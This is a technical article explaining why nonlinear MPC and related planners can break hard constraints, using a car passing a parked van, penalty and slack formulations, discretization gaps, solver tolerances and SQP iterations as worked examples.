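# Constraint violations by approximate planners: nonlinear MPC, MPPI and the cross-entropy method

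## What a planner does and what counts as a violation

In planning by optimization, a computer program uses a model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead and searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. Engineers use it to steer robots, drones and cars and to run chemical plants. According to *acados*, a paper on software for such planners (Verschueren, Frison and colleagues, 2019), chemical processing was the main early use because a plant changes slowly enough to leave time for a long calculation before each adjustment. Better algorithms and faster hardware have since brought the method to systems that need a new decision many times a second. Much of its appeal is that a designer can specify limits along with the goal, such as a minimum distance from every obstacle. However, the algorithms used in practice solve the resulting problem only approximately, so a plan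 can break a limit that the designer explicitly set.

### The planning problem

Take a car that must reach a goal 40 m ahead, with a van parked halfway. Every tenth of a second the car's computer can set the steering and the acceleration. Its planner looks four seconds ahead, which makes forty time steps with two numbers each, so a plan for this car is a list of eighty numbers. In symbols, the planner's task is:

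```
minimize     ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + ... + ℓ(x(T-1), u(T-1))
choosing     u(0), u(1), ..., u(T-1)
subject to   x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))    for t = 0, ..., T-1
             g(x(t), u(t)) ≤ 0         for t = 0, ..., T-1
             x(0) = the state of the car now
```

The state x(t) is the car's position, heading and speed at step t, and the action u(t) is its steering and acceleration at that step. The horizon T is the number of steps in the plan, here forty. The model f takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The cost ℓ scores each step, for instance by the remaining distance to the goal plus a small penalty for sharp steering. Many versions of the problem add a cost or a condition on the final state x(T).

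The function g expresses the constraints. If d(t) is the distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the van, and the designer wants at least 3 m between them, then g = 3 − d(t). A negative value means there is room to spare, and a positive value is the number of metres by which the plan breaks the constraint. Speed and steering limits are other components of g, written in the same form. A plan is feasible if it satisfies every constraint according to the planner's own model. As written, g ≤ 0 is a hard constraint, because the problem does not allow a plan to break it in exchange for reaching the goal sooner.

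The car executes only the first of the forty actions and measures its new state, then the planner solves the whole problem again with the horizon moved forward by one step. This is called model predictive control, or MPC. Replanning lets the car correct for the model's recent errors, but it puts a deadline on the calculation. The quadrotor controller in *ISB-NMPC* (2026) plans half a second ahead, in ten intervals, and must produce a new plan every 20 milliseconds. A shorter horizon makes each solve quicker but the solution worse, a trade-off that *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (2025) treats as basic to the method.

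### Why one parked van makes the problem hard

Suppose one feasible plan passes 4 m to the left of the van and its mirror image passes 4 m to the right, each with a metre to spare. If the two plans are averaged action by action, each left turn cancels a right turn, and the averaged plan drives straight at the middle of the van, where d = 0 and g = 3.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. The set of feasible plans for the car is not convex, so the planning problem is nonconvex. The van is one cause. Another is that the car's motion is a nonlinear function of its steering, and Sambharya, Anand and Pappas (2026) point out in *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* that nonlinear dynamics are enough to make the problem nonconvex. Obstacles are the standard example, and they split the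 good plans into separate groups with bad ones in between.

The distinction matters because computers can solve convex problems reliably. In a convex problem, a plan that no small change improves is also the best plan overall, whereas in a nonconvex problem it may be only a local optimum. Boyd and Vandenberghe explain in *Convex Optimization* that local methods can handle large nonconvex problems, but they need an initial guess and give no information about how far the answer is from the best one. Global methods find the best answer, but in the worst case their computing time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

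For the car, the local method's initial guess determines which side it passes on. A solver that starts with a plan curving left will refine it into the best way of passing on the left, even if the road to the right is much shorter. In *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments*, de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2024) plan for a robot moving among pedestrians and put two plans in the same class if one can bend smoothly into the other without touching an obstacle. Left and right are therefore different classes. If the initial guess changes from one cycle to the next, the robot can keep switching between them, which de Groot and colleagues count among the causes of unsafe motion. They optimize one plan in each of several classes in parallel and execute the feasible plan with the lowest objective value. This is harder in a crowd because ten obstacles allow as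 many as 1,024 combinations of left and right.

A planner can search all the combinations when the problem is small, but the general case is hard. *Semidefinite Relaxations for Collision-Free Motion Planning* (2026) notes that an efficient algorithm finds the shortest path for a point robot among round obstacles in the plane, but that the problem is NP-hard in three dimensions with flat-sided obstacles. This means that no known algorithm has a running time that stays manageable on every large instance. According to *Piecewise-Linear Motion Planning amidst Static, Moving, or Morphing Obstacles* (2020), Reif proved that even finding a feasible path, or correctly reporting that none exists, is PSPACE-hard in general, which is at least as hard as NP-hard. These results concern the worst cases in families of ever larger problems, so they don't imply that planning for one car and one van is hard.

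Some methods do much better than the worst case. In *Motion Planning around Obstacles with Convex Optimization*, Marcucci, Petersen and colleagues (2022) cut the free space into obstacle-free convex regions and plan through them. For what they call a limited but important class of problems, their planner usually finds the best plan in a few seconds and computes a bound on how far the plan could be from the best, but it isn't guaranteed to work on every instance. A few seconds is more than a hundred times the quadrotor's 20 milliseconds. Sampling-based planners, which build a path by connecting random points, are guaranteed to find a feasible path eventually if one exists. A car whose next action is due in a tenth of a second can't rely on either kind of planner.

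Sambharya and colleagues offer a partial way round this for a particular controller. Before deployment, with no real-time deadline, they search a known set of starting states for the largest gap between the controller's local solution and the best one. In some of their examples that gap was zero, so every solution the controller could return from those states was optimal. The guarantee comes from analysing one system in advance and does not carry over to a different car or street.

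### Three questions about a broken constraint

If the car comes too close to the van, "the planner broke its constraint" could describe three different failures, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

Sometimes no feasible plan exists, and then no solver can prevent a violation. Suppose the van blocks a narrow street and the car approaches at 20 m/s. If the car can brake at up to 8 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop, so at 24 m from the van it can no longer avoid a collision.

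A planner with a short horizon may not detect a problem at this point. If the horizon is one second, a plan that holds full speed covers 20 m and ends 4 m from the van, keeping the required 3 m at every step. The plan is feasible even though the car can no longer avoid a violation. A feasible plan now therefore does not guarantee a feasible plan at later steps. Control engineers call the missing property recursive feasibility, which means that if the problem has a solution at one step, it has one at the next. Benders, Ferranti and Köhler (2025), in *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, explain that the usual way to secure it is to require every plan to end in a state from which a simple backup controller can stay safe indefinitely. For the car, that could mean ending every plan at a standstill.

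Sambharya and colleagues stress that recursive feasibility is conditional. If the planning problem has a solution at one step, it will have one at the next, but the property does not guarantee that the first problem has a solution. Benders and colleagues add that moving obstacles can destroy the property, because a plan that was safe a moment ago may not satisfy the updated constraints. To prove safety among moving obstacles, the designer has to assume something about how they behave.

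**Did the solver find a feasible plan?** A solver may miss a feasible plan even when one exists. *ISB-NMPC* proves that a best plan exists for the quadrotor if there is at least one feasible sequence of commands. The paper describes this as an existence result only, since its real-time solver generally returns a local solution.

An infeasible plan is worse than a mediocre one. *ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) tests this with a U-shaped obstacle between start and goal and an initial guess that runs straight into the cavity. To get out, the path would first have to become longer and violate the constraint by more. OBCA, a local method that only follows downhill directions, got stuck in the cavity and never produced a feasible path. The paper's own method, which also uses a map of how the free regions connect, found a way around the obstacle. The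 scenario was designed to expose this weakness, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

Solver manuals treat stopping at an infeasible point as ordinary. Artelys' *Feasibility and infeasibility*, a page of the manual for the commercial solver Knitro, warns that the solver can stop at a point from which any small move makes the violation worse, even though the user's problem has a solution, and that only a global solver can rule this out. It recommends restarting from a different point. The free solver Ipopt, documented by COIN-OR, reports the same situation with the message "Converged to a point of local infeasibility. Problem may be infeasible." The message says "may" because the solver cannot distinguish a problem without a solution from a search that got stuck. In Ipopt's success message, "optimal" means locally optimal, within a numerical tolerance.

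A solver can also run out of iterations or time. Ipopt has separate messages for the two cases, and a planner on a moving car will encounter both. The quadrotor's solver typically takes about 10 of its allotted 20 milliseconds, but *ISB-NMPC* does not present this as a worst-case guarantee. Didier, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* that a solver that exhausts its iterations before reaching a feasible plan can give the robot an unsafe action. Planners that search by random sampling can also fail to find a feasible plan, since a finite set of samples may not contain one.

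A plan that is feasible under the model f can still violate constraints when the car executes it. Suppose the model assumes dry asphalt and braking at 8 m/s², but the road is wet and the car brakes at only 5 m/s². The stopping distance from 20 m/s is then 40 m instead of 25 m, and even a perfect solver would not detect the error. Verschueren and colleagues give model mismatch and outside disturbances as practical reasons to soften constraints, because either can push the system into a state where the hard-constrained problem has no solution.

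A plan can also violate a constraint between time steps, even if the model's predictions are correct at every step. Marcucci and colleagues observe that sampling-based planners typically check a path for collisions only at a finite number of points. With steps of half a second, a car at 20 m/s moves 10 m between checks. It can cross a circle of radius 3 m around the van between two checks, so a plan can satisfy the stated constraint at every step and still drive through the van.

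### Predicted and executed violations

A predicted violation occurs when a plan breaks a constraint according to the planner's own model. Suppose the car's solver runs out of time and returns a plan that passes 2.6 m from the van's centre at step 20. Then g(x(20), u(20)) = 0.4, and evaluating g along the plan reveals the violation before the car moves. Either no feasible plan existed or the solver did not find one, but the value of g alone is not enough to tell which.

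An executed violation occurs when the car actually breaks the constraint, whatever the model predicted. For example, the plan may pass the van at 3.2 m, but the car slides on a wet patch and violates the constraint by coming within 2.7 m. Because the plan was feasible, evaluating g along it would not reveal the violation. Detecting it requires running the car or a simulator more accurate than the planner's model.

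Neither kind of violation implies the other. A predicted violation at step 20 is two seconds away, and the planner will replan about twenty more times before the car gets there, which often removes the violation. An experiment therefore needs to count both faulty plans and collisions, because many faulty plans never lead to a collision and some violations, like the one on the wet road, happen without a faulty plan.

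The same vocabulary applies when neural networks take over parts of the problem. A learned world model is a neural network that replaces f and is trained to predict the next state from the current state and an action. A guardrail cost is a cost term, fixed by the designers, that is meant to keep an AI system's plans away from harmful outcomes, as in the computer scientist Yann LeCun's proposal for safe AI. The system satisfies the guardrail only if the solver finds a plan that respects it and the learned model's predictions are accurate in the states the plan reaches.

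## Writing a constraint into the planning problem

The rule about the parked van entered the planning problem as a hard constraint, g = 3 − d(t) ≤ 0 at every step. A designer can instead make the constraint soft, so that a plan may break it but is penalized for doing so. The usual way is to add a slack variable s(t) ≥ 0 for each step, relax the constraint to g ≤ s(t), and add a penalty on the slack to the cost function. A plan that passes the van at 2.6 m then needs a slack of 0.4 at that step. How close the car comes to the van depends on the size and shape of the penalty.

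### The same limit as a constraint and as a price

A problem with a single unknown number is enough to compare the options:

```
minimize  (u − 2)²    subject to  u ≤ 1
```

The objective alone would give u = 2. With the hard constraint the answer is u = 1, at a cost of 1.

Now suppose the designer removes the constraint and adds a quadratic penalty, ρ times the square of the violation. For u above 1 the cost is (u − 2)² + ρ(u − 1)², and its derivative is zero where

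```
2(u − 2) + 2ρ(u − 1) = 0,    so    u = 1 + 1/(1 + ρ)
```

The violation is 0.1 at ρ = 9 and 0.01 at ρ = 99. No finite weight brings it to zero, because a small step δ past the limit lowers the objective by about 2δ and adds a penalty of ρδ². However large ρ is, the reduction exceeds the penalty when δ is small enough.

A linear penalty adds ρδ to the objective for the same step, which otherwise lowers the objective by about 2δ. Once ρ reaches 2, the step no longer lowers the total, and the solution is exactly u = 1. For smaller ρ, the violation is 1 − ρ/2, for example 0.5 at ρ = 1. Mathematicians call a penalty exact if some finite weight gives the same solution as the constrained problem.

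The designer could also add a fixed penalty for any violation, whatever its size. The best plan that keeps the limit is u = 1, which has a cost of 1. The best plan that breaks it is u = 2, where the penalty is the only cost. The solution is therefore u = 1 if the penalty is above 1, and u = 2 if it is below 1, as if there were no limit.

The four versions differ more when the limit is impossible to keep. Suppose some physical cause prevents u from going below 1.5:

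| How the designer writes u ≤ 1 | Answer | Answer if u cannot go below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 1 | none |
| Linear penalty, weight 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Quadratic penalty, weight 99 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| Fixed charge of 3 | 1 | 2 |

With a hard constraint, the designer has no weight to tune, and no gain elsewhere can justify a violation. The hard constraint's weakness, shown by the empty cell in the table, is that it gives no answer when every plan violates the limit. The fixed charge always gives an answer, and it matches the common intuition that all collisions are equally bad. However, when a violation is unavoidable, the charge doesn't favor a smaller one. It is also flat on both sides of the limit, so a gradient-based solver can't use it to decide which way to move. Planners that sample whole plans and compare their total costs don't need gradients and can use it.

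The choice between linear and quadratic penalties is mostly between accuracy and ease of solving. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* describes the quadratic penalty as popular for its simplicity despite important disadvantages, and warns that the kink in an exact penalty at zero violation can create complications. Slack variables remove the kink. For problems with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming* (Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini, 2023) proves that minimizing the kinked penalty gives the same plan as minimizing a smooth cost with slacks. A slack larger than the violation only adds cost, so at the optimum every slack equals its violation.

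Numerical difficulties can remain even then, so the driving controller in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses quadratic slacks.

The two penalties also distribute an unavoidable violation differently. If a plan must violate a limit by a total of 2 m over two steps, a linear penalty is the same for 2 m at one step as for 1 m at each. A quadratic penalty is twice as large for the single 2 m violation. A designer can add the two penalties together. The sum is still exact at the same linear weight, because its slope at zero comes from the linear term alone, and the quadratic term penalizes large violations more heavily.

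A designer who keeps the pure quadratic penalty can compensate by tightening the limit. In the example with ρ = 99, replacing u ≤ 1 by u ≤ 98/99 moves the answer to exactly 1. But that correction is right only for this objective. With (u − 4)² instead, the same tightened limit would give u = 1.02.

The units of the slack also matter. Hajieghrary and colleagues write their collision constraint as the squared safe distance minus the squared actual distance, so their slack is in square metres. With a safe distance of 3 m, a slack of 0.4 means the car passes at 2.93 m, whereas the same slack on the plain distance means it passes at 2.6 m. A weight tuned for one form is therefore wrong for the other, even though both require the same safe distance.

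### When a linear penalty is exact

The linear penalty can be exact in other problems too. *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (Burke, 1991) traces the idea to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967. In planning, if the problem with hard constraints has a solution and the weight on the total violation is large enough, the softened problem has the same solution.

How large the weight must be depends on the multipliers. A constraint's multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable cost falls as the designer loosens that constraint. In the example, changing the limit from 1 to b gives a best cost of (b − 2)², which falls at a rate of 2 when b = 1. The multiplier is therefore 2, the same as the threshold found above. In a convex problem with several constraints, a weight at least as large as the largest multiplier is sufficient.

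The main practical difficulty is that the multipliers change as the car moves. Suppose the objective is (u − a)², where a depends on the car's current state. The threshold is then 2(a − 1). A weight of 3 is exact when a = 2, but at a = 4 the threshold is 6, and the same weight gives u = 2.5, a violation of 1.5. A designer who tests the planner in ordinary traffic can easily choose a weight that is too small for the rare situations where the multiplier is large.

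According to Falsone and colleagues, *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) requires the weight to be large enough for every state from which the hard-constrained problem has a solution, and proposes a procedure for finding such a weight. Kerrigan and Maciejowski judged the procedure computationally intensive because it must list every possible combination of active constraints, meaning those that hold with equality. With one constraint at each of forty steps, there can be about a trillion combinations. According to *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance*, designers usually choose the degree of softening by trial and error.

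Choosing a very large penalty weight is not a safe solution. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* confirms that a penalty can lose exactness if its linear term is too small, but gives an example in which a large linear term is harmful.

Falsone and colleagues also proved that when the hard-constrained problem has no solution, increasing the weight brings the softened plan closer to one that first minimizes the total violation and only then the original cost. Their proof covers linear models with quadratic costs and linear constraints, so it does not apply directly to a car steering around a van. A weaker guarantee holds for nonconvex problems. Under certain regularity conditions, a local optimum of the hard-constrained problem is also a local optimum of the softened one when the weight is large enough. The softened problem may have other local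 optima, and some of them may be plans that pass through the van.

All of these results describe the exact solution of the softened problem, so they guarantee nothing about the plan a solver returns when it runs out of time. In the small example, a solver that starts at u = 2 and stops halfway to the answer returns u = 1.5, even if the weight is far above the threshold. A nonzero slack in a returned plan therefore has at least three possible causes: the constraint was impossible to satisfy, the weight was too small, or the solver had not finished.

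### When no feasible plan exists

If the hard-constrained problem has no solution, the solver returns an error status instead of a usable plan. The car still needs a steering angle and a brake pressure for the next tenth of a second, so another part of the program has to choose them. Numerow, Zanelli and colleagues (2024) handle solver failures in *Inherently robust suboptimal MPC for autonomous racing with anytime feasible SQP* by continuing with the previous plan, shifted by one step.

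Falsone and colleagues describe two standard ways to handle a planning problem that has no feasible plan. The minimal-time approach finds the earliest moment from which the constraints can hold permanently and enforces them only from then on. The violation ends as soon as possible, but it may be large in the meantime. The soft-constraint approach uses slack variables, so a plan exists as long as the remaining hard constraints are compatible.

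Designers disagree about which constraints should stay hard. Actuator limits clearly should, because if the brakes can deliver only 8 m/s², the car cannot follow a plan that assumes 12 m/s², whatever the penalty. Falsone and colleagues say that safety constraints typically cannot be relaxed either, and that soft constraints are for comfort and performance. Yet both vehicle controllers soften their safety limits. Hajieghrary and colleagues keep bounds on acceleration, steering and speed hard but soften collision avoidance, giving it their largest penalty. Numerow and colleagues do the same with the track boundary for miniature race cars. They point out that disturbances do not affect the commands, so a planner can always respect limits on those, but a disturbance can push a car off the track.

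The vehicle designers have the better argument when a violation is unavoidable, because a car that is about to leave the track still needs a plan. But a soft constraint is useful only if less total slack means less harm, which may not be true of an ordinary distance constraint.

Return to the narrow street, where the car, at 20 m/s, is 24 m from the van's centre and needs 25 m to stop. Full braking would at least make the collision much slower, but the planner's model contains no collisions. It predicts that a braking car comes to rest 1 m past the van's centre and stays there, and that a car at full speed passes through the van and continues down the road. Adding up the violations of the 3 m rule over the forty steps gives:

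```
full braking:   49 m in total
full speed:      5 m in total   (1 m, 3 m and 1 m at three steps)
```

A linear slack summed over the steps therefore gives the full-speed plan a much lower objective value, and a larger weight widens the gap. The order is the same with a quadratic slack. Early work on soft constraints, as Falsone and colleagues describe it, penalized the peak violation instead of the sum, but here both plans pass through the van's centre, so both have a peak violation of 3 m.

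Because the van blocks the street, a better formulation is p ≤ 21 m, where p is the distance travelled. This keeps the car at least 3 m short of the van's centre and also rules out every position past the van. The total violation is then about 85 m for full braking and 841 m for full speed, so braking has the lower penalty. The two formulations are equivalent for every plan that stops in time.

### Violations between time steps

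Planners usually check constraints only at the time steps, because enforcing them at every instant would mean infinitely many constraints. Steps shorter than the half-second ones in the earlier example shorten the unchecked intervals but do not eliminate them.

At 20 m/s and 0.1 s per step, the car still moves 2 m between checks. An obstacle 1 m across can fall between two of them, and if the timing were random, this would happen in half the plans that drive straight through its middle. But the solver adjusts the speed, which changes where the checks land. If a check one second ahead lands on the obstacle's centre, slowing from 20 to 19.5 m/s moves that check back to the near edge, and the next one lands beyond the far edge. The plan then satisfies every constraint in the problem, and it may well have a lower objective value than a detour.

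At this step length, the car cannot jump over the whole 3 m circle around the van, but it can cut across the edge. If two successive checks both find the car exactly 3 m from the van's centre, it comes within √(3² − 1²), or about 2.83 m, between them. For straight motion past a fixed obstacle, the designer can prevent this by enlarging the radius at the checks to √(3² + 1²), about 3.16 m. The same formula gives 1.12 m for the 1 m obstacle, whose radius is 0.5 m. With the larger radius, the planner rejects some safe plans. A shorter step avoids this, but halving the step doubles the number of actions and constraints in the problem.

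Replanning does not necessarily catch a violation that falls between two checks. The controller by Hajieghrary and colleagues uses steps of 0.1 s and replans every 0.1 s. If a car with this controller follows its plan exactly, each new plan checks the same instants as the previous one, so the violation goes undetected until it happens. A planner that replans at intervals shorter than its time step checks new instants each time and is more likely to detect the violation.

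### Solver tolerances

Even at the checked instants, a solver that reports success has satisfied the constraints only within a tolerance. COIN-OR's *Ipopt Options* lists the defaults for Ipopt, the solver that Hajieghrary and colleagues use. Normal success requires a rescaled measure of the overall error below 10⁻⁸ and no constraint off by more than 0.0001 in its original units. Ipopt also stops if 15 iterations in a row reach a looser "acceptable" level, because rounding errors are then assumed to prevent anything better. At that level a constraint may be off by as much as 0.01, so a program that treats both endings as success accepts violations of that size.

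Whether this matters depends on the units. If the designer expresses the distance to the van in metres, the two tolerances are 0.1 mm and 1 cm, which are negligible beside a 3 m margin. In kilometres, the same settings allow violations of 10 cm and 10 m.

The tolerance also applies to the model. In the planning problem, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) is a constraint, and many solvers adjust the predicted states along with the actions. Each predicted position can then differ slightly from the position that the model would compute from the previous state. At the acceptable level, forty position errors of 1 cm in the same direction add up to 40 cm. The predicted path may stay 3 m from the van while the actions, simulated with the same model, bring the car to 2.6 m from it. Simulating the actions from the current state reveals the difference.

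Ipopt also relaxes simple bounds, such as a maximum steering angle, by a tiny amount before it starts, and its reported violation does not count this relaxation. By default it does not move the final answer back inside the original bounds, but the option honor_original_bounds makes it do so. The amounts are too small to affect a car's path, but a program that compares commands with the exact limit may reject a plan that Ipopt reported as satisfying every bound. A designer can avoid both problems by giving the solver slightly tighter limits than the ones that must hold, for example 3.01 m instead of 3 m.

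## Solving with gradients under a time limit

A tolerance of a centimetre limits constraint violations only if the solver finishes, and on a moving car it often has to stop sooner. The solver improves a guess over a series of iterations, and at the deadline the program has to use the latest plan. That plan can break a constraint by far more than the tolerance, because the usual gradient-based methods satisfy nonlinear constraints only once they converge.

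### One SQP iteration

Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) replaces the car's nonconvex problem with a series of quadratic problems, which have a quadratic cost and linear constraints. If the cost curves upward in every direction, a quadratic problem is convex and a computer can solve it reliably. One iteration has four steps:

1. Take a guess for the whole plan, meaning the forty actions u(t) and the predicted states x(t). The usual guess is the previous plan, shifted by one time step.
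2. Linearize. At every time step of the guess, compute the derivatives of the model, A(t) and B(t), and of the constraints, C(t) and D(t). These give the change in the next state and in g when the state or the action changes slightly.
3. Solve the quadratic problem below for the best changes dx(t) and du(t).
4. Add the changes to the guess and go back to step 2.

```
minimize     a quadratic approximation of the cost
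choosing     dx(0), ..., dx(T) and du(0), ..., du(T-1)
subject to   dx(t+1) = A(t) dx(t) + B(t) du(t) + [f(x(t), u(t)) − x(t+1)]
             g(x(t), u(t)) + C(t) dx(t) + D(t) du(t) ≤ 0
             dx(0) = measured state − x(0)
```

The term in square brackets is the gap between the next state the model predicts and the next state in the guess. Each iteration is meant to close these gaps and remove the constraint violations.

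*Unifying Sequential Quadratic Programming and Linear-Parameter-Varying Algorithms for Real-Time Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that the linear approximation is reliable only near the guess. If the quadratic problem returns zero changes, the guess satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions of the original problem. A plan that meets these conditions is feasible, and under mild conditions every local optimum meets them. Until the changes reach zero, the method doesn't guarantee that the plan is feasible or that it meets the other KKT conditions.

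Solvers differ in how they approximate the cost in step 3. The Gauss-Newton method leaves out the curvature of the model and the constraints, which keeps the quadratic problem convex. Gauss-Newton shrinks the error by a roughly constant factor per iteration, whereas a solver that includes the curvature roughly squares the error once it is close to the solution.

Many solvers check whether the full step improves the plan and shorten the step if it doesn't. Verschueren and colleagues' solver always takes the full step, because the check makes the computing time unpredictable. They argue that the shifted previous plan is usually close to the solution anyway.

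### Interior-point solvers

In the earlier example of minimizing (u − 2)² subject to u ≤ 1, Ipopt would instead add a barrier term −μ log(1 − u), which grows to infinity as u approaches 1. The minimum is at u = 0.952 for μ = 0.1 and at u = 0.995 for μ = 0.01. As the solver reduces μ step by step, the minimum approaches the limit from the allowed side.

An interior-point solver that stops early can violate nonlinear constraints. Ipopt rewrites g ≤ 0 as g + s = 0 with s > 0 and applies the barrier to s. It keeps s positive throughout, but it satisfies g + s = 0 and the equations of the car's motion only in the limit. Before it converges, g can therefore be positive even though s is too.

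Ipopt accepts a step if it sufficiently reduces either the constraint violation or the objective plus its barrier terms. When no acceptable step exists, it temporarily reduces only the violation. It reports local infeasibility if this search stalls at a point that still violates the constraints.

### Staying inside a disc

Braking and cornering share a tyre's limited grip. Let x be the braking and y the cornering, both as fractions of the maximum. The plan must satisfy x² + y² ≤ 1, so the allowed combinations form a disc of radius 1.

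Suppose the current guess is full braking, (1, 0). There the constraint function x² + y² − 1 is zero and its derivatives are 2 and 0, so the linearized constraint is 2(x − 1) ≤ 0, or x ≤ 1, which doesn't limit the cornering y. The point (1, 0.3) satisfies it but is √1.09 ≈ 1.044 from the centre. A solver that stops at this point returns a plan that needs 4.4% more grip than the tyres have.

To follow the iterations, let the cost be the squared distance from (1.2, 0.3), a combination of braking and cornering that would suit the manoeuvre but exceeds the available grip. Gauss-Newton SQP then gives:

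| Iteration | Braking | Cornering | Grip needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 1.000 | 0.000 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 104.4% |
| 2 | 0.975 | 0.233 | 100.26% |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.245 | 100.01% |
| Best allowed point | 0.970 | 0.243 | 100% |

The solver converges quickly, but every iterate before the end lies outside the disc. The line x = 1 touches the disc at the guess, so any step along it leaves the disc. For this constraint, x² + y² exceeds 1 by exactly the square of the step length. The first step had length 0.3, so the violation was 0.09. The violation therefore reaches zero only when the step length does, and a solver that stops after a large step returns a point with a large violation.

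Linearizing the model of the car's motion causes the same kind of error. A car moving 2 m per time step at an angle of 0.3 radians to the road covers 2 sin(0.3) m sideways in each step, but a linearization at zero angle gives 2 × 0.3 m. After ten steps the linear prediction is 6 m sideways, while the nonlinear model gives 5.91 m. A plan that keeps exactly 3 m from the van in the quadratic problem can come within about 2.91 m when the program simulates the plan's actions with the planner's own nonlinear model.

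Shortening the step is an obvious remedy. *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Perspective on Optimal Control* (2026) argues that a suitable step length keeps the next guess feasible if the current one is. For curved constraints, this holds only approximately. In the example, a tenth of the step leads to (1, 0.03), which still needs 0.045% more grip than is available, and only a step of length zero along this line stays within the limit. A shorter step makes the violation much smaller but slows progress.

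If the size of the violation can be bounded, a designer can also allow for it by tightening the constraint in advance. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) derives such a bound for a related method, which repeatedly solves a problem with the model's coefficients frozen at the latest guess. The constraint error after ρ iterations is at most a constant times γ^(ρ−1) times the distance between the first iterate and the final answer. With γ = 0.5, the bound after five iterations is a sixteenth of the bound after one. The designer still has to know the constant and the initial distance, and γ must be below 1 in every state the car may reach.

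The problem is easier when the model and the constraints are linear, because linearizing them causes no error. *REAP-T* (2025), a MATLAB toolbox for MPC that tolerates early termination, takes the matrices of a linear system. The toolbox would suit many industrial plants, but not a car that has to steer around a van.

The solver for the quadratic problem may also have to stop early. Verschueren and colleagues note that the solver qpOASES still returns a meaningful answer in that case, because the answer solves a slightly different problem. When qpDUNES is interrupted, it returns a point that is neither feasible nor optimal for any neighbouring problem.

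### Staying outside a disc

The van constraint is the reverse of the grip limit, because the car must stay outside a circle. If we measure distances from the van's centre in units of 3 m, with x across the road and y along it, the constraint is 1 − x² − y² ≤ 0.

At the guess (1, 0), the linearized constraint is x ≥ 1, and every point that satisfies it lies outside the circle. The same is true for any other guess that gives a usable linearization. The new position therefore doesn't violate the circle constraint, but the quadratic problem also excludes many safe positions, such as (0, 2), which is well ahead of the van.

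The trouble starts when the guess lies inside the circle. For a guess at (a, 0), the linearized constraint is x ≥ (1 + a²)/(2a):

| Guess, distance to the side of the van's centre | Linearized constraint on the new position |
|---|---|
| 3 m | at least 3 m to the side |
| 1.5 m | at least 3.75 m |
| 0.3 m | at least 15.15 m |
| 0 m | 1 ≤ 0, impossible |

At the centre, both derivatives of x² + y² are zero, so dx and dy drop out and the condition becomes 1 ≤ 0. The quadratic problem therefore has no solution, and its constraint gives no direction in which to move the plan.

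A guess near the centre can also fail. Suppose the car must pass at least 3 m to the side of the van's centre, and the road leaves room for up to 5 m on either side. If the guess puts the car level with the van and less than 1 m to the side, the linearized constraint requires the car to be more than 5 m to the side. The quadratic problem then has no solution, although the original problem may have an easy one.

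Part of this difficulty comes from squaring the distance. With the plain form g = 3 − d, linearizing at any guess to the right of the centre gives a constraint that requires a position at least 3 m to the right, even if the guess is only a centimetre off. The plain form is a problem only at the centre, where d has no derivative and a program that computes it divides zero by zero. The squared form has derivatives everywhere, but near the centre they are too small to be useful.

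Slack variables remove the error message but don't give the solver a direction in which to move the plan away from the van. At the centre of the van, the softened constraint is 1 ≤ s, so every small change to the plan has the same penalty. If driving straight ahead has the lowest cost before the penalty is added, the solution to the quadratic problem leaves the plan unchanged. The solver then reports that it has converged, with a slack of 1 and a plan that goes through the middle of the van.

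The most natural starting guess, driving straight down the lane, produces something close to an exact hit on the centre. If the van stands in the middle of the lane, x = 0 at every step of the guess. The constraint's derivative then points along the road, so the constraint can make the car brake or speed up but never moves it sideways. Shifting the guess slightly to the left or right solves this.

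A solver that starts on the wrong side of the van can get stuck even if it starts far from the van's centre. Suppose the road edge allows the car to go only 2 m to the left of the centre but 5 m to the right. On the left, the plan can't satisfy both the edge limit and the 3 m rule, and the smallest total violation is 1 m. To reach the right, the planned position has to move across the van, where the violation rises to 3 m before it falls to zero. A method that only follows local improvements therefore stays on the left and reports local infeasibility, although a feasible plan exists a few metres away.

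Didier and colleagues say the quality of an SQP solution depends heavily on the initial guess. If that guess leads to a poor local solution, more computing time doesn't help, because further iterations only refine the same solution.

### One quadratic problem per control step

The car replans every tenth of a second, and the problem usually changes little in between. The real-time iteration scheme (RTI) therefore solves only one quadratic program per control step, executes the first action, and uses the shifted result as the next initial guess. It spreads the iterations over the drive instead of finishing each problem before the next arrives.

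The scheme also reduces the delay between measurement and action. In the quadratic problem above, the new measurement appears only in the last line, so the computer can linearize the problem before the measurement arrives. Some variants update the derivatives in only some of the control steps. Verschueren and colleagues justify the approximation by noting that the surroundings keep changing, so a precise solution is useless if it arrives after the deadline.

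Liao-McPherson, Nicotra and Kolmanovsky (2019), in *Time Distributed Optimization for Model Predictive Control*, analyse when such a scheme keeps up. Let e be the distance between the current plan and the local optimum it is tracking, and D the most that this optimum can move between two control steps, given how far the state has changed. Their main inequality is then:

```
next e  ≤  a × (e + D),    provided that  e + D ≤ ε
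```

The factor a is below 1 and shrinks with each extra SQP iteration per control step. ε is the radius within which the solver converges.

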